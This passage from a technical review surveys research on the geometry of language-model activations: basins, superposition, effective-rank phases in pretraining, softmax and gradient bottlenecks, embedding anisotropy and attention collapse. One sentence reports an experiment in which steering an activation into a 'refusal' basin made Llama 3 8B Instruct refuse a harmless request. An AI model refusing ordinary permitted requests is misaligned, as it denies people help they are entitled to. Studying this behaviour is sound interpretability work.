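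On a circle through two natural activations, the layers compressed the area around each one and stretched the region between them. This shrinks small errors near a natural activation relative to the gaps between activations, so the researchers call each area a basin. Pairs of synthetic activations mostly shared one basin. As synthetic activations passed through more layers, their growth approached that of natural ones, which the researchers interpret as movement towards natural regions.

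Finlayson and colleagues then used the basins to choose how strongly to steer Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese. For each activation, they picked the strength that would move it to the bottom of the neighbouring basin. On web text outside the dataset used for tuning, the model's most likely next token was Chinese 77.9% of the time, compared with 74.8% for the best fixed strength. The gain is small but supports the idea that the basins affect behaviour. In a separate test on Llama 3 8B Instruct, pushing a single token's activation into a "refusal" basin made the model refuse a harmless request.

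The researchers call the work largely exploratory, and expect that very similar activations may still lie on a low-dimensional manifold within this landscape. Gupta and colleagues found that the days of the week behave like seven separate states, which is consistent with this view. A smooth curve fitted through the days may therefore pass through a series of basins.

### Packing many features into few dimensions

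A model may need to represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. The features' directions then overlap, so each feature interferes with others. If features occur independently, this interference is mostly noise and the best arrangement keeps the overlaps small, but interference between correlated features can be useful.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, studied this with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. If feature j has value f_j and direction w_j, the reconstruction of feature i is

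ReLU(|w_i|² f_i + Σ_{j≠i} (w_i · w_j) f_j + b_i)

where b_i is a learned offset and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The sum is the interference. When "December" appears in a passage, it adds to the evidence for "Christmas", so overlapping directions help if the two words often occur together.

The network was first trained on twelve features whose correlations formed a ring. With fewer than six dimensions, it arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten, it mostly placed them in opposite pairs and used the ReLU to remove the interference. With twelve, each feature had its own direction, perpendicular to the others, and the circle disappeared. In a similar network trained on Wikipedia text, the months also formed a circle, which disappeared as the number of dimensions grew. Having few dimensions therefore favours a curve when the features' correlations already have that shape.

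### Inherited waves or an efficient code?

Karkada and colleagues derive the ripples from word co-occurrence, while Gurnee and colleagues see them as an efficient code for later layers to read. A rippled curve is evidence for both explanations, because their mathematics is nearly the same. Both start with a matrix whose entries depend only on the distance between two values, and keep its leading eigenvectors. The matrix describes the text in the first explanation and the similarities that the computation needs in the second.

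If the ripples are inherited, co-occurrence should determine their sizes, and those sizes should not change when the model has to do more with the concept. The same shapes should also appear in systems with no later layers, such as word embeddings, where the circle of months does appear. If training selects the ripples because they are useful, faster waves should grow when a task requires finer distinctions, and useful shapes should appear even where the inputs have no matching correlations.

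Prieto and colleagues confirmed the last of these predictions in small networks, one trained on modular addition and another on the compass direction between pairs of US cities. Each pair appeared only once, so the inputs were uncorrelated, but the networks still formed circles and a map. Both networks kept at least 93% accuracy with only the directions that held these shapes, while removing those directions cut accuracy to 3% for addition and 22% for the cities.

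Text statistics and computational need can each produce these shapes alone, and both can act on the same shape. Statistics are the better-supported cause of the circle of months, because Llama does not use the circle's twelve-month period to do addition. Computational need is the stronger explanation for the curve of character counts, because the model builds that curve from token lengths and relies on it to predict line breaks. Karkada and colleagues also accept that models compute with shapes inherited from text statistics.

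An experiment could separate the two causes by changing the task without changing how often any two words co-occur. Researchers could invent twelve month names and train two models from scratch on text in which nearby months co-occur more often. Both models would also read statements of the form "k months after X is Y", with X and k chosen evenly from all twelve possibilities. In one model's text Y would be the correct month, and in the other's it would be random, so only the first model would have any arithmetic to learn. Each pair of words would still co-occur as often in one text as in the other, because knowing only X or only k gives no information about Y.

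If the ripples come entirely from pairwise statistics, their relative sizes should be the same in both models. If computation also shapes the ripples, their relative sizes should differ, and removing the ripples that changed should impair the first model's arithmetic. The text should contain no ordinary numbers, since the model might otherwise learn to add in base 10 instead of using the circle.

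## How does dimension change during pretraining, and why?

During pretraining, the effective rank of a language model's activations falls, rises and then falls again, although the loss goes down almost steadily. Text statistics and the demands of computation cannot explain this on their own, because both stay the same throughout training. The order in which a model learns must also matter, and that depends on the loss, the optimiser and the output layer.

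### Three phases

Li and colleagues tracked these changes in saved checkpoints of OLMo 2 (1 and 7 billion parameters) and Pythia (160 million to 12 billion). They ran each checkpoint on 15,000 sequences from FineWeb, a collection of web text, and computed the covariance matrix of the last token's activations at the last layer. They calculated the effective rank and a decay exponent α from the matrix's eigenvalues, fitting the i-th eigenvalue to i^(−α). A higher α means fewer directions hold most of the variance.

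The effective rank first collapses during warm-up, the opening stretch of training in which the step size increases. Checkpoints from this phase produce repetitive text unrelated to its context. The effective rank then grows two- to threefold, before falling again as variance concentrates along the leading components. The same sequence appears in intermediate layers and across different test datasets and sample sizes. OLMo 2 7B, which was trained on about 4 trillion tokens, showed signs of further expansion and compression late in training.

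Razzhigaev and colleagues had earlier found that intrinsic dimension, estimated with TwoNN and averaged across layers, rises and then falls during pretraining in BLOOM, Pythia and TinyLlama models. This pattern had no clear relation to the length of warm-up. The later expansion and compression therefore appear in both intrinsic dimension and effective rank, but the early collapse may be specific to effective rank.

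Golowich and colleagues found that low-rank approximations of OLMo 1B's logit matrix, which contains its predictions, became much more accurate early in pretraining, then slowly less accurate. This resembles the collapse and expansion of the activations, but the predictions did not change again in a way that matched the final compression.

Li and colleagues link the expansion to memorising short phrases. They compared Pythia's answer probabilities on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, with those of an ∞-gram model, which finds the longest ending of the current text that occurs in the training data and predicts the next token from what followed it there. About 89% of the matching endings had five tokens or fewer. Agreement between the two models peaked late in the expansion, then levelled off or fell slightly. Most of the improvement in TriviaQA accuracy came afterwards, during compression.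 Li and colleagues attribute this improvement to better use of long context, but TriviaQA also tests stored facts, so learning more facts could also explain it.

They describe these links as primarily correlational. Across Pythia checkpoints, for instance, the correlation between SciQ accuracy and effective rank was between −0.64 and −0.89. But SciQ accuracy improved during both expansion and compression, so improvement does not require effective rank to fall. Many quantities drift in one direction over a training run, and any two of them will be correlated.

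### A toy model of expansion and compression

To look for a cause, Li and colleagues studied a model small enough to analyse. It has no attention and only two matrices, θ and W. For an input x whose correct next token is c,

features: f(x) = θx

logits: z = W f(x)

loss: −ln p_c, where p = softmax(z)

This is the cross-entropy loss that language models use. The number of features, d, corresponds to the activation's width, and W has one row w_j for each token j. The inputs are perpendicular, so changing the features of one input doesn't affect the others.

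The derivative of the loss with respect to logit j is the error e_j, which is p_j − 1 for the correct token and p_j for every other token. Gradient descent moves the weights against the slope of the loss. In the simplified dynamics that Li and colleagues analyse, one step of size η gives

change in f(x) = −η Σ_j e_j(x) w_j

change in w_j = −η Σ_x e_j(x) f(x)

The features of an input move towards the vector of the correct next token and away from the vectors of other tokens. Each token's vector moves towards the features of the inputs it correctly follows. A frequent token follows more inputs, so its vector gets a larger total push and separates from the rest sooner.

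If the features and output matrix start in balance, with equal matrices of dot products between their d columns, they keep the same singular values σ_i and the same directions in feature space. Each singular value then changes at the rate

change in σ_i = η g_i σ_i

where g_i measures how strongly the current errors call for more of direction i. Li and colleagues conclude that training tends to put new information into directions that are already large.

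Growth in proportion to size does not cause compression by itself. If g_i were the same for every direction, all the singular values would grow by the same percentage and the effective rank would stay constant. Compression requires the remaining errors to make g_i larger for the larger directions, and token frequency and the number of features affect whether they do.

In the toy model, frequent tokens separate first and set the main directions. As the model's predictions of these tokens become more confident, it spreads their features across these directions and the effective rank rises. Rare tokens separate later. By then the model has no unused directions, so it has to distinguish rare tokens within the existing ones, relying most on the dominant one. This lowers the effective rank even if the variance doesn't shrink along any direction. For example, if the variances along two directions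 grow from 1 and 1 to 8 and 2, the effective rank drops from 2 to about 1.65.

Li and colleagues tested this account by changing one condition at a time.

| Toy model | Effective rank after warm-up |
|---|---|
| Unequal token frequencies, too few features | Rises, then falls |
| Equal token frequencies | Keeps rising |
| Enough features: 3 for 4 tokens | Keeps rising |
| Squared error instead of cross-entropy | Rises quickly, then levels off |

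When all tokens are equally frequent, no group is learned later than the rest. If the model has enough features, tokens learned later can have their own directions, which raises the effective rank. Three features are enough for four tokens because adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax output, so only three independent differences matter. With squared error and unequal frequencies, the model learned only the most frequent tokens.

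These controls isolate the causes of compression in the toy model. Language models also have skewed token frequencies and far fewer coordinates than vocabulary items, so the explanation is plausible for them too. But the toy model has only a few dimensions, and its features are linear. It doesn't show how far a model with 4,096 coordinates should compress, or why the same phases appear in the middle layers. A stronger test would be to pretrain transformers on artificial text with equal token frequencies and check whether compression disappears.

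### What the output layer limits

Having fewer features than tokens also puts a hard limit on a model's predictions. Stack the final activations for C different contexts into a matrix H with D columns, where D is the width of the model. If W is the output matrix and V the size of the vocabulary, the logits are

L = H Wᵀ, with C rows and V columns

The logit matrix L is a product whose first factor has D columns, so its rank is at most D. Converting logits to log-probabilities subtracts the same number from every entry in a row, which can raise the rank by at most one. If the true log-probabilities have a rank above D + 1, the model cannot match all of them exactly. Zhilin Yang and colleagues named this limit the softmax bottleneck in a 2018 paper.

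*Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) proves that, despite this limit, two dimensions are enough to give the most likely token a probability as close as desired to the correct one, whatever the vocabulary size. This is possible because the output vectors of all the tokens can be placed at different points on a circle. An activation that points at the token that should come next then gives that token the highest logit. Lengthening the activation raises the token's probability towards 1, and shortening it makes the distribution more even. However, two dimensions are not enough to set the probabilities of all the other tokens independently.

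The softmax bottleneck cannot explain an intrinsic dimension near 20. For Qwen 3 8B, it only limits the rank of the logits to at most 4,096, and activations that fill all 4,096 directions satisfy this limit. The limit also rises in proportion to width, unlike the intrinsic dimension of Pythia's activations.

### Does the output layer hold back learning?

Godey and Artzi argue that the output layer also harms training, by compressing the signal that the other layers learn from. The errors on the logits form a vector e with V entries. Backpropagation multiplies e by Wᵀ to get the D numbers that reach the final activation. This multiplication removes any part of e that is at right angles to all the columns of W.

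Godey and Artzi found that in GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 models, the part of the logit gradient lost at the output matrix was 95% to 99% as long as the full gradient. The lost and surviving parts are perpendicular, so by Pythagoras' theorem the surviving part is 14% to 31% as long as the original, rather than 1% to 5%. This is consistent with the cosine similarities of about 0.1 to 0.3 that they also report. A random 4,096-dimensional subspace of Qwen 3 8B's 151,936-dimensional logit space would preserve about 16% of the length. The output matrix seems to do little to retain the gradient's main directions, although a relatively small number of well-chosen directions could capture 50% to 70% of the signal.

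To measure how much a low-rank output matrix slows training, researchers trained eight models of about 2 billion parameters on 11 billion tokens. All had the same layers, with a width of 4,096, but each model's output matrix was a product of two smaller matrices that limited its rank to a value between 32 and 4,096. The rank-4,096 model reached the rank-32 model's final loss after 700 million tokens, about a sixteenth of the data.

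This experiment changes two things together, because a low-rank output matrix restricts both the gradient and the predictions the model can make. Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, separated them by lowering only the rank of the gradient sent back to the earlier layers, while keeping the predictions and the output matrix's own updates intact. In a model of width 96, halving the rank of this gradient raised the loss by 0.059. Halving the rank of the output matrix raised it by 0.180, so most of that harm did not come from the lower-rank gradient sent to the earlier layers.

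Training still updates the output matrix with the part of the gradient that doesn't reach the activations. When Murugan removed that part from the updates in an even smaller model, the loss rose from 2.26 to 2.89. In another test, he added up to 3,840 output tokens that were never correct. This made the compression much more severe, but the loss hardly changed.

Murugan's larger model has only 2.26 million parameters, so the size of these effects may differ at the scale of Godey and Artzi's models. His results still weaken their causal claim, because their main experiment cannot show that the gradient caused the slower learning. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) proposes a second path for predictions and gradients that would ease both limits.

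The gradient bottleneck may slow learning, but it does not explain why activations have so few dimensions. As long as W has full rank, the gradient that reaches the final activation can point in any of its D directions.

### Rare tokens and the offset of the embeddings

Skewed token frequencies also affect where the embeddings lie. In 2019, Gao, He and colleagues reported in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models* that most learned word vectors ended up in a narrow cone. Their models used weight tying, in which one matrix serves as both the embedding and output matrix.

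The usual explanation was that rare tokens drift together because they are almost always wrong answers. Whenever a token is wrong, training pushes its vector away from the current final activation h, so rare tokens receive almost the same pushes. *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (2021) supported this by freezing the embeddings of rare tokens during training, which reduced the clustering across the entire vocabulary.

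*Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) shows that this explanation is incomplete, because plain gradient descent leaves the average embedding unchanged. The gradient for token j's vector is e_j h, and the errors e_j sum to zero because the probabilities sum to 1. For example, if the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.6, a common wrong token 0.39 and a rare wrong token 0.01, plain gradient descent moves their vectors by amounts proportional to +0.4h, −0.39h and −0.01h, which sum to zero.

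Most developers train language models with Adam, an optimiser that divides each update by the square root of a running average of past squared gradients. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that this average is roughly proportional to a token's frequency. If the rare token is 100 times less frequent than the other two, Adam makes its step 10 times larger relative to theirs. The steps become +0.4h, −0.39h and −0.1h, so the average embedding moves in the direction of −h.

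They tested this by giving all the embeddings the same running average and leaving Adam unchanged for the other weights. In models with 125 to 760 million parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, the average embedding was 73% to 82% as long as a typical embedding with standard Adam, and at most 3% as long with the modified version. The loss was also slightly lower with the modified version. Because only the optimiser changed, this is strong evidence that Adam's scaling causes the offset. The result also fits the earlier freezing experiment, which removed the oversized steps for rare tokens.

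Daniel Biś and colleagues had already shown in 2021 that subtracting the average leaves the embeddings spread almost evenly. The narrow cone therefore comes mostly from the embeddings' shared offset from the origin and is not a sign of low dimension. This explanation applies to the embedding matrix, and some researchers attribute the anisotropy of deeper activations to attention.

### Gradients along the dominant directions

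In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) propose that token frequency also affects the shape of the cloud. They followed each token's embedding across checkpoints after warm-up and measured its average distance from its own mean position. In the decoders Pythia and SmolLM2, this distance correlated at about −0.5 with the logarithm of the token's frequency, so more frequent tokens tended to stay within smaller volumes. In EuroBERT, an encoder trained to fill in masked words, the correlation was −0.2 in the smaller model and +0.1 in the larger one.

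These volumes measure how much a stored vector moves during training. They do not measure how widely a token's activations vary between contexts, although Bernas and colleagues treat the movement in their theory as a sample of the token's possible representations. Adam's larger relative steps for rare tokens could also contribute to the correlation.

The second part of their argument concerns the layers that process the embeddings. For a matrix that multiplies activations x, the gradient is a sum over token positions,

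gradient = Σ δ xᵀ

where δ is the error signal arriving at the matrix's output. Each term changes how the matrix responds to inputs along x. Directions in which activations vary a lot therefore tend to receive large updates, and directions in which they hardly vary receive small ones. Bernas and colleagues suggest that this feeds on itself, because later activations come to depend more on the strengthened directions.

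They tested the alignment in ten encoders and decoders. For selected tokens, they found the leading principal components of activations from the first 30% of training, then divided the gradient's squared size along these directions by its squared size along an equal number of perpendicular directions. The ratio was usually well above 1. At the input to OLMo 1B's last layer, it fell from about 66 early in training to 27 near the end. In the larger EuroBERT model, it fell from about 21 to 1.6.

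Some of this alignment follows from the formula alone. If activations vary ten times as much along one direction as along another, and the error signals are unrelated to the activations, the squared gradient is about 100 times larger along the first. The perpendicular directions have low variance by construction, so a ratio above 1 is expected. The decline late in training may be because Bernas and colleagues kept using the early directions after the activations had changed. Their results are consistent with a feedback loop, but testing for one would require weakening the gradient along the dominant directions and checking whether the activations spread out more evenly.

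### A preference for low-rank weights

Gradient descent can favour low rank even without skewed frequencies, if the weights start small. Suppose two singular values in the toy model both start at 0.01, and one grows at twice the exponential rate of the other because the error is larger in its direction. When the first reaches 1, the second has reached only 0.1. The logits depend on the product of the features and the output matrix, so the two directions contribute in proportion to the squares of their singular values, 1 and 0.01. The model is almost rank 1 at this point, although it may learn the second direction later. The simplified word2vec model learns its directions one at a time for the same reason.

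This preference concerns the order of learning and can disappear as training continues. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, can produce a lasting preference. With plain gradient descent, this is equivalent to adding (λ/2) times the sum of squared weights to the loss. For a single matrix with singular values s_i, that penalty is (λ/2) Σ s_i², which is very weak for small singular values, so it shrinks them without removing them.

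The penalty acts differently on a product of two matrices, AB. It is smallest for a given singular value s when each factor has a singular value of √s, which makes it (λ/2)(s + s) = λs. Its slope is λ however small s is, so a direction that reduces the loss too little disappears completely.

Suppose the matrix that best fits the data by squared error has singular values of 5, 1 and 0.3, and λ is 0.5. Weight decay on a single matrix divides each value by 1.5, giving 3.33, 0.67 and 0.2, so the rank is still 3. Weight decay on two factors subtracts 0.5 from each value, stopping at zero, which gives 4.5, 0.5 and 0, so the rank falls to 2.

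Transformers contain such products in their attention heads. A head's scores depend on its query matrix times its key matrix, and its output depends on W_V W_O, with no nonlinear function between the matrices in either product. The derivation is only a guide to practice, because Pythia and OLMo 2 used AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the rescaled gradient. Weight decay in AdamW is therefore not exactly equivalent to a penalty on squared weights.

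Low-rank attention weights alone would not confine the activations to a few directions, because the residual stream also contains the embedding and the MLP outputs, and different heads can write to different subspaces. Researchers could test whether weight decay lowers the dimension of activations by pretraining the same model with several strengths of weight decay and comparing the effective rank of the activations on the same text.

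## Does attention pull representations towards a few directions?

Each attention head averages vectors from the current and earlier positions. An average is never more extreme than the values that go into it, so stacking attention layers could make the vectors for all the tokens in a prompt alike, regardless of the text or training. This happens in networks that contain only attention. A full transformer also has skip connections, which add each block's output to the existing vector. These keep the token vectors distinct, but the vectors can still end up pointing in nearly the same direction.

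### Why repeated averaging makes tokens alike

Suppose each layer replaces every token's vector with a weighted average of all of them, and ignore the value and output matrices. Take one coordinate, whose largest value over the tokens is M and whose smallest is m. If every token gives every other token and itself a weight of at least ε, no new value can be higher than (1 − ε)M + εm or lower than (1 − ε)m + εM. Therefore

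new range ≤ (1 − 2ε) · (M − m)

If two tokens start at 0 and 1, and each attends to itself with weight 0.75 and to the other with weight 0.25, their values are 0.25 and 0.75 after one layer and 0.375 and 0.625 after two. The gap halves at every layer. In a decoder, the first position can attend only to itself, so its vector doesn't change and the others converge to it.

In *Attention is not all you need*, Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) proved that real attention collapses much faster than this, because its weights depend on the tokens. Write each token as a shared vector plus its own deviation. The score between a query and a key then contains several terms. Softmax cancels any term that is the same for every key, and a term that is the same for every query makes all positions attend in the same way. Only the product of the query's deviation and the key's deviation makes different positions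 attend differently. The outputs differ by this product times the deviations again, which gives a cube:

new deviation ≤ c · (old deviation)³

where c depends on the size of the weight matrices. If c is 1 and the deviation starts at 0.5, the bound falls to 0.125, then 0.002, then 0.000000007. The proof guarantees collapse only when the weights and the starting deviation are small enough, but Dong and colleagues saw it more widely. They ran BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, three language models from 2018 and 2019, on 128-token excerpts from Wikipedia biographies. As soon as they removed the skip connections, the token vectors in all three converged rapidly.

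Keeping the MLPs did not visibly slow the collapse, although in theory it could. An MLP that stretches distances by up to a factor λ multiplies c by λ, and its nonlinearity can raise the rank. But these MLPs were trained on inputs that arrived through skip connections, so the test does not show how much MLPs trained without them would slow the collapse.

### What skip connections preserve

With skip connections, the output of an attention network is a sum over paths. A network with two layers of one head each has four paths: through neither head, through only the first, through only the second, and through both. The path through neither head carries the original embeddings unchanged, so the tokens don't have to converge.

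Dong and colleagues also measured how much paths of each length contribute. They trained small six-layer transformers to memorise labels, sort letters and find the corners of a set of points, then tested them using paths of only one length at a time. Paths through a single head reached accuracies above 0.8, 0.6 and 0.65 on the three tasks, while long paths did little better than guessing. This implies that most of the usable information had gone through little averaging.

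Averaging still has an effect when there is a skip connection, as a two-token example shows. The token vectors start at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and each layer adds their mean to both.

| Layers | First token | Second token | Difference | Cosine | Distance at unit length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, −1) | 0 | 1.41 |
| 1 | (1.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 1.5) | (1, −1) | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| 2 | (2.5, 1.5) | (1.5, 2.5) | (1, −1) | 0.88 | 0.49 |
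| 3 | (4.5, 3.5) | (3.5, 4.5) | (1, −1) | 0.97 | 0.25 |

The difference never shrinks and the covariance does not change, but the mean doubles at each layer, so after L layers the cosine is (4^L − 1)/(4^L + 1). The last column matters because most models normalise the input to each block. By the fourth layer, the block would receive two vectors only 0.25 apart, although the residual stream still holds the full difference.

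In *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking*, Cirrincione (2026) proves that attention with a skip connection raises the rank of almost any set of token vectors that lacks full rank, even without an MLP. On this view, the MLP is irreplaceable because it creates directions outside the span of the embeddings. But a guarantee about exact rank does not rule out near-collapse. The two tokens in the table have rank 2 at every layer, and their cosine still approaches 1.

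Attention can also push tokens apart. If each layer subtracts half the mean instead of adding it, the mean halves at each layer and the cosine falls to −0.60, −0.88 and −0.97 after one, two and three layers. The value matrix determines whether attention draws tokens together or pushes them apart.

*Dynamical Properties of Tokens in Self-Attention and Effects of Positional Encoding* (Pham, Nguyen The and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions for more general weights. Its model keeps the skip connection, leaves out normalisation and MLPs, and uses the same weights in every layer. Let W be the query matrix times the transposed key matrix, divided by the usual scaling factor, and let A = W(Vᵀ)⁻¹, where V is the value matrix. If A is symmetric and its eigenvalues are all positive, the distances between tokens, under a measure defined by A, never shrink. If A's eigenvalues are all negative, the distances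 never grow, and if W's eigenvalues are also all positive, every token shrinks to zero.

In simulations with other randomly chosen weights, the token vectors usually grew without limit and formed a few groups, each heading in a common direction. The vectors in GPT-2 also grew this way after the researchers removed its normalisation and MLPs. A 24-layer model that they trained with both still had groups of tokens following similar paths in its later layers.

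### Tokens as particles on a sphere

If normalisation keeps every token at the same length, only directions are left, and the tokens move over the surface of a sphere. Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers*, treat them as particles and the depth of the network as time. Each token x_i moves towards the weighted average

Σ_j a_ij x_j, with a_ij proportional to exp(β x_i · x_j)

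where β sets how sharply attention favours similar tokens. The simplified model has one head, no MLP and no causal mask, and its query, key and value matrices all equal the identity in every layer. Under these assumptions the tokens end up at a single point. They first form a few clusters quickly, and the clusters then merge in pairs, much more slowly.

Two tokens are enough to see why there are two speeds. If γ is their cosine, the equation reduces to

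rate of change of γ = 2(1 − γ²) / (1 + e^(β(1 − γ)))

One unit of time corresponds roughly to one layer. With β = 1, two perpendicular tokens reach a cosine of 0.9 in about 2 units. With β = 10, they take about 1,100 units, because each token's attention weight on the other starts at only 0.00005. Two tokens that already have a cosine of 0.9 reach 0.99 in about 1.5 units even at β = 10. Sharp attention (high β) therefore tightens existing clusters within a few layers, but merging separate clusters would take far more layers than any current model has.

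Later proofs extend both halves of this result. Bruno, Pasqualotto and Agazzi (2024), in *Emergence of meta-stable clustering in mean-field transformer models*, show that a very large number of tokens that start evenly spread stay close to a long-lived structured arrangement. *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* (2024) proves that tokens still cluster eventually under the mask that decoders use, with weaker assumptions than the proofs for full attention need. Rigollet (2025), in *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers*, calculates exact clustering rates for tokens that start at equal angles to each other, and these rates depend on the type of normalisation.

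There is little evidence from trained models. Geshkovski and colleagues tested ALBERT, which uses the same weights in every layer and can therefore be run for more layers than it was designed to have. They gave it one paragraph from Wikipedia and compared the representations of every pair of tokens. The number of pairs with a cosine near 1 grew over the model's 24 layers, and the tokens clustered further when they ran 48, so the model was only partway to the limit at its normal depth. Models with different weights in each layer, and with MLPs that move tokens in other ways, may not cluster in the same way.

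### Is anisotropy inherent to transformers?

Activations from different texts also tend to have high average cosine similarity, a property called anisotropy, and researchers disagree about whether attention causes it. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2023) tested the main rival explanation, that rare tokens cause it, in *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* A year later, they attributed it to self-attention in a longer version of the paper, *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*.

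CharacterBERT, CANINE, ByT5 and MANTa-LM read characters or bytes, yet all had high average cosines in at least one layer. If rare tokens were the only cause, these models should be close to isotropic. Average cosines were also high in transformers trained on other kinds of data, including the speech models wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and Whisper, where they were at least 0.2 in every layer. Most convolutional image networks, which combine neighbouring pixels with fixed weights, were nearly isotropic. But the image transformer MiT was isotropic too, and another, ViT, had low cosines in every layer. These networks also differ in their data, objectives and normalisation, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of attention.

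Godey and colleagues added the same offset to every embedding in 16 random sequences of 512 embeddings, then fed the sequences to a single untrained BERT block. The outputs had a slightly higher average cosine similarity than the inputs for every offset size, as in the two-token example. A large offset also concentrated attention on fewer tokens.

*Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* tracks the queries and keys across saved checkpoints of a BERT model. In most heads, the average query and the average key came to point in the same or opposite directions, their dot product grew in size, and attention became sharper. The paper proposes that training might favour anisotropy because sharp attention needs large dot products, and a shared drift in the queries and keys produces them.

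The algebra of softmax leaves a gap in this explanation. Split the query into the average query q̄ and a deviation δq, and each key k_j into k̄ and δk_j. The score is then

q · k_j = q̄·k̄ + δq·k̄ + q̄·δk_j + δq·δk_j

The first two terms are the same for every key, so softmax cancels them, and the growth of q̄·k̄ cannot sharpen attention by itself. A shared offset can sharpen attention only through the third term, which makes every query favour the same tokens. That could help a head that always attends to the first token, but not one that must pick different tokens for different queries. The paper acknowledges that its evidence is correlational and that sharp attention might be possible without anisotropy.

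Anemily Machina and Robert Mercer replied in 2024 with *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*. Their counterexample is the larger Pythia models, whose embedding spaces they found to be isotropic. They attribute this to the final layer normalisation, which training adjusts in these models so that it spreads the vectors out. The dispute may partly be about where to measure, because vectors can share a large offset inside a network and lose it at the last step. Schulte and Rügamer found average cosines near 0.8 across the layers of Pythia 6.9B.

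Attention can amplify an existing offset, but "inherent" is too strong if it means that every transformer must be anisotropic at every layer. Without an offset, there is nothing to amplify. If the two tokens start at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), their mean is zero and adding it changes nothing. Token frequencies and the Adam optimiser give the embeddings an offset before the first attention layer, so the two explanations may describe successive steps of one process. Researchers could test this by training the same transformer with standard Adam and with the version that removes the offset, then comparing how fast the average cosine rises from layer to layer.

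### Low-rank keys

*All Routes Lead to Collapse* (Balasubramanian, 2026) measures how concentrated the keys are in nine GPT-2 and Pythia models, using 150 Wikipedia sequences of 128 tokens. For each head, it calculates the share of the variance among a sequence's keys that lies along their top eight principal components, then averages over the layers.

He compared these shares with two baselines. One replaces the keys with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance, and the other shuffles the order of the tokens. The range comes from five of the nine models.

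| Model | Coordinates per key | Real keys | Shuffled | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 64 | 0.774 | 0.514 | 0.294 |
| GPT-2 XL | 64 | 0.737 | 0.415 | 0.294 |
| Pythia 160M | 64 | 0.885 | 0.819 | 0.294 |
| Pythia 1B | 256 | 0.572 | 0.370 | 0.160 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 80 | 0.753 | 0.539 | 0.262 |

The Gaussian column shows how much concentration a small sample produces by chance. If the variance is spread equally over 64 directions, any eight should hold 12.5% of it, but in a sample of 128 tokens the top eight hold 29%. The top eight directions for real keys hold well above 29% in all nine models.

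Pythia 160M has the highest share in the table, at 0.885, but shuffling the tokens only lowers it to 0.819, so hardly any of the concentration depends on token order. In the larger models, more of the concentration depends on order.

It is unclear exactly what that comparison removes. Balasubramanian describes it as permuting token positions while preserving the distribution of the keys. But reordering keys that have already been computed doesn't change their principal components, so the real and shuffled columns would be identical. The shuffle must have changed the keys themselves, perhaps because the model read the words in scrambled order. If so, the gap between the columns measures the effect of word order on the keys.

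Low-rank keys don't imply a low-rank residual stream either. The key matrix selects at most 64 to 256 directions from the stream, and a head that attends to one kind of token may need only a few of them.

The best test of whether attention causes this concentration comes from outside language. Balasubramanian trained pairs of networks on three small graphs of linked web pages. Both networks in each pair had the same depth and width and averaged over neighbouring pages, but one learned its averaging weights through attention and the other used fixed weights. The attention networks had more of their variance in the top four directions on all three graphs, by 28, 18 and 9 percentage points. The networks with fixed weights already had 69% to 85% of their variance in the top four, so most of the concentration came from averaging in general.

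### Attention sinks and massive activations

In most language models, many heads give much of their attention to the first token of the prompt, even when it carries no useful meaning. Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues named such tokens attention sinks. In the nine models that Balasubramanian measured, the most attended token received over 20% of a layer's attention from 9% to 25% of the way through the network, and 57% to 78% at the peak. If every position spread its attention evenly over the tokens it can access, the first of 128 tokens would receive about 4%.

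The same tokens usually carry massive activations. Mingjie Sun and colleagues found in 2024 that a few coordinates of the residual stream can be up to 100,000 times larger than the others, and that these values hardly depend on the input. After normalisation, these coordinates dominate the token's vector, so its key and value are nearly constant too. A head can then learn queries that match this key by default. This match is the third term of the score above, which raises the same token's score for every query.

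An attention sink can reduce collapse, even though every position takes its information from the same place. If the sink's value vector is small, the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream, so the tokens mix less. Federico Barbero and colleagues argued in 2025 that models attend to the first token because this protects them from too much averaging.

A single token with massive activations can make a prompt's representations look almost one-dimensional by linear measures. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens whose vectors are all perpendicular to each other. If the first vector has length 1,000 and the other 99 have length 10, the first principal component accounts for 99% of the variance, and the effective rank is about 1.1. Without the first token, the effective rank is 98.

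Attention's pull towards a few directions is probably the main reason representations appear compressed in the middle layers. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs are Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2025), Enrique Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved that a massive activation must lower the entropy of a prompt's singular values. In models with 410 million to 120 billion parameters, attention sinks and compression both appeared when the first token's vector became extremely long. Experiments that interfered with the massive activations supported the link.

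The same effect may explain an earlier finding by Razzhigaev and colleagues. They found that in decoders such as OPT, Llama 2 and Falcon, the share of variance along the top component is highest in the middle layers, whereas in encoders such as BERT it varies much less with depth. In BLOOM and Pythia decoders, this share grew during training and then levelled off. The researchers pooled tokens from many positions, so if their samples included the first token of each passage, a single vector per passage could produce the peak. Repeating the measurement without those tokens would show whether it does. The three phases of pretraining that Li and colleagues reported need a different explanation, because they used only the last token of each long sequence.

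### One prompt or many?

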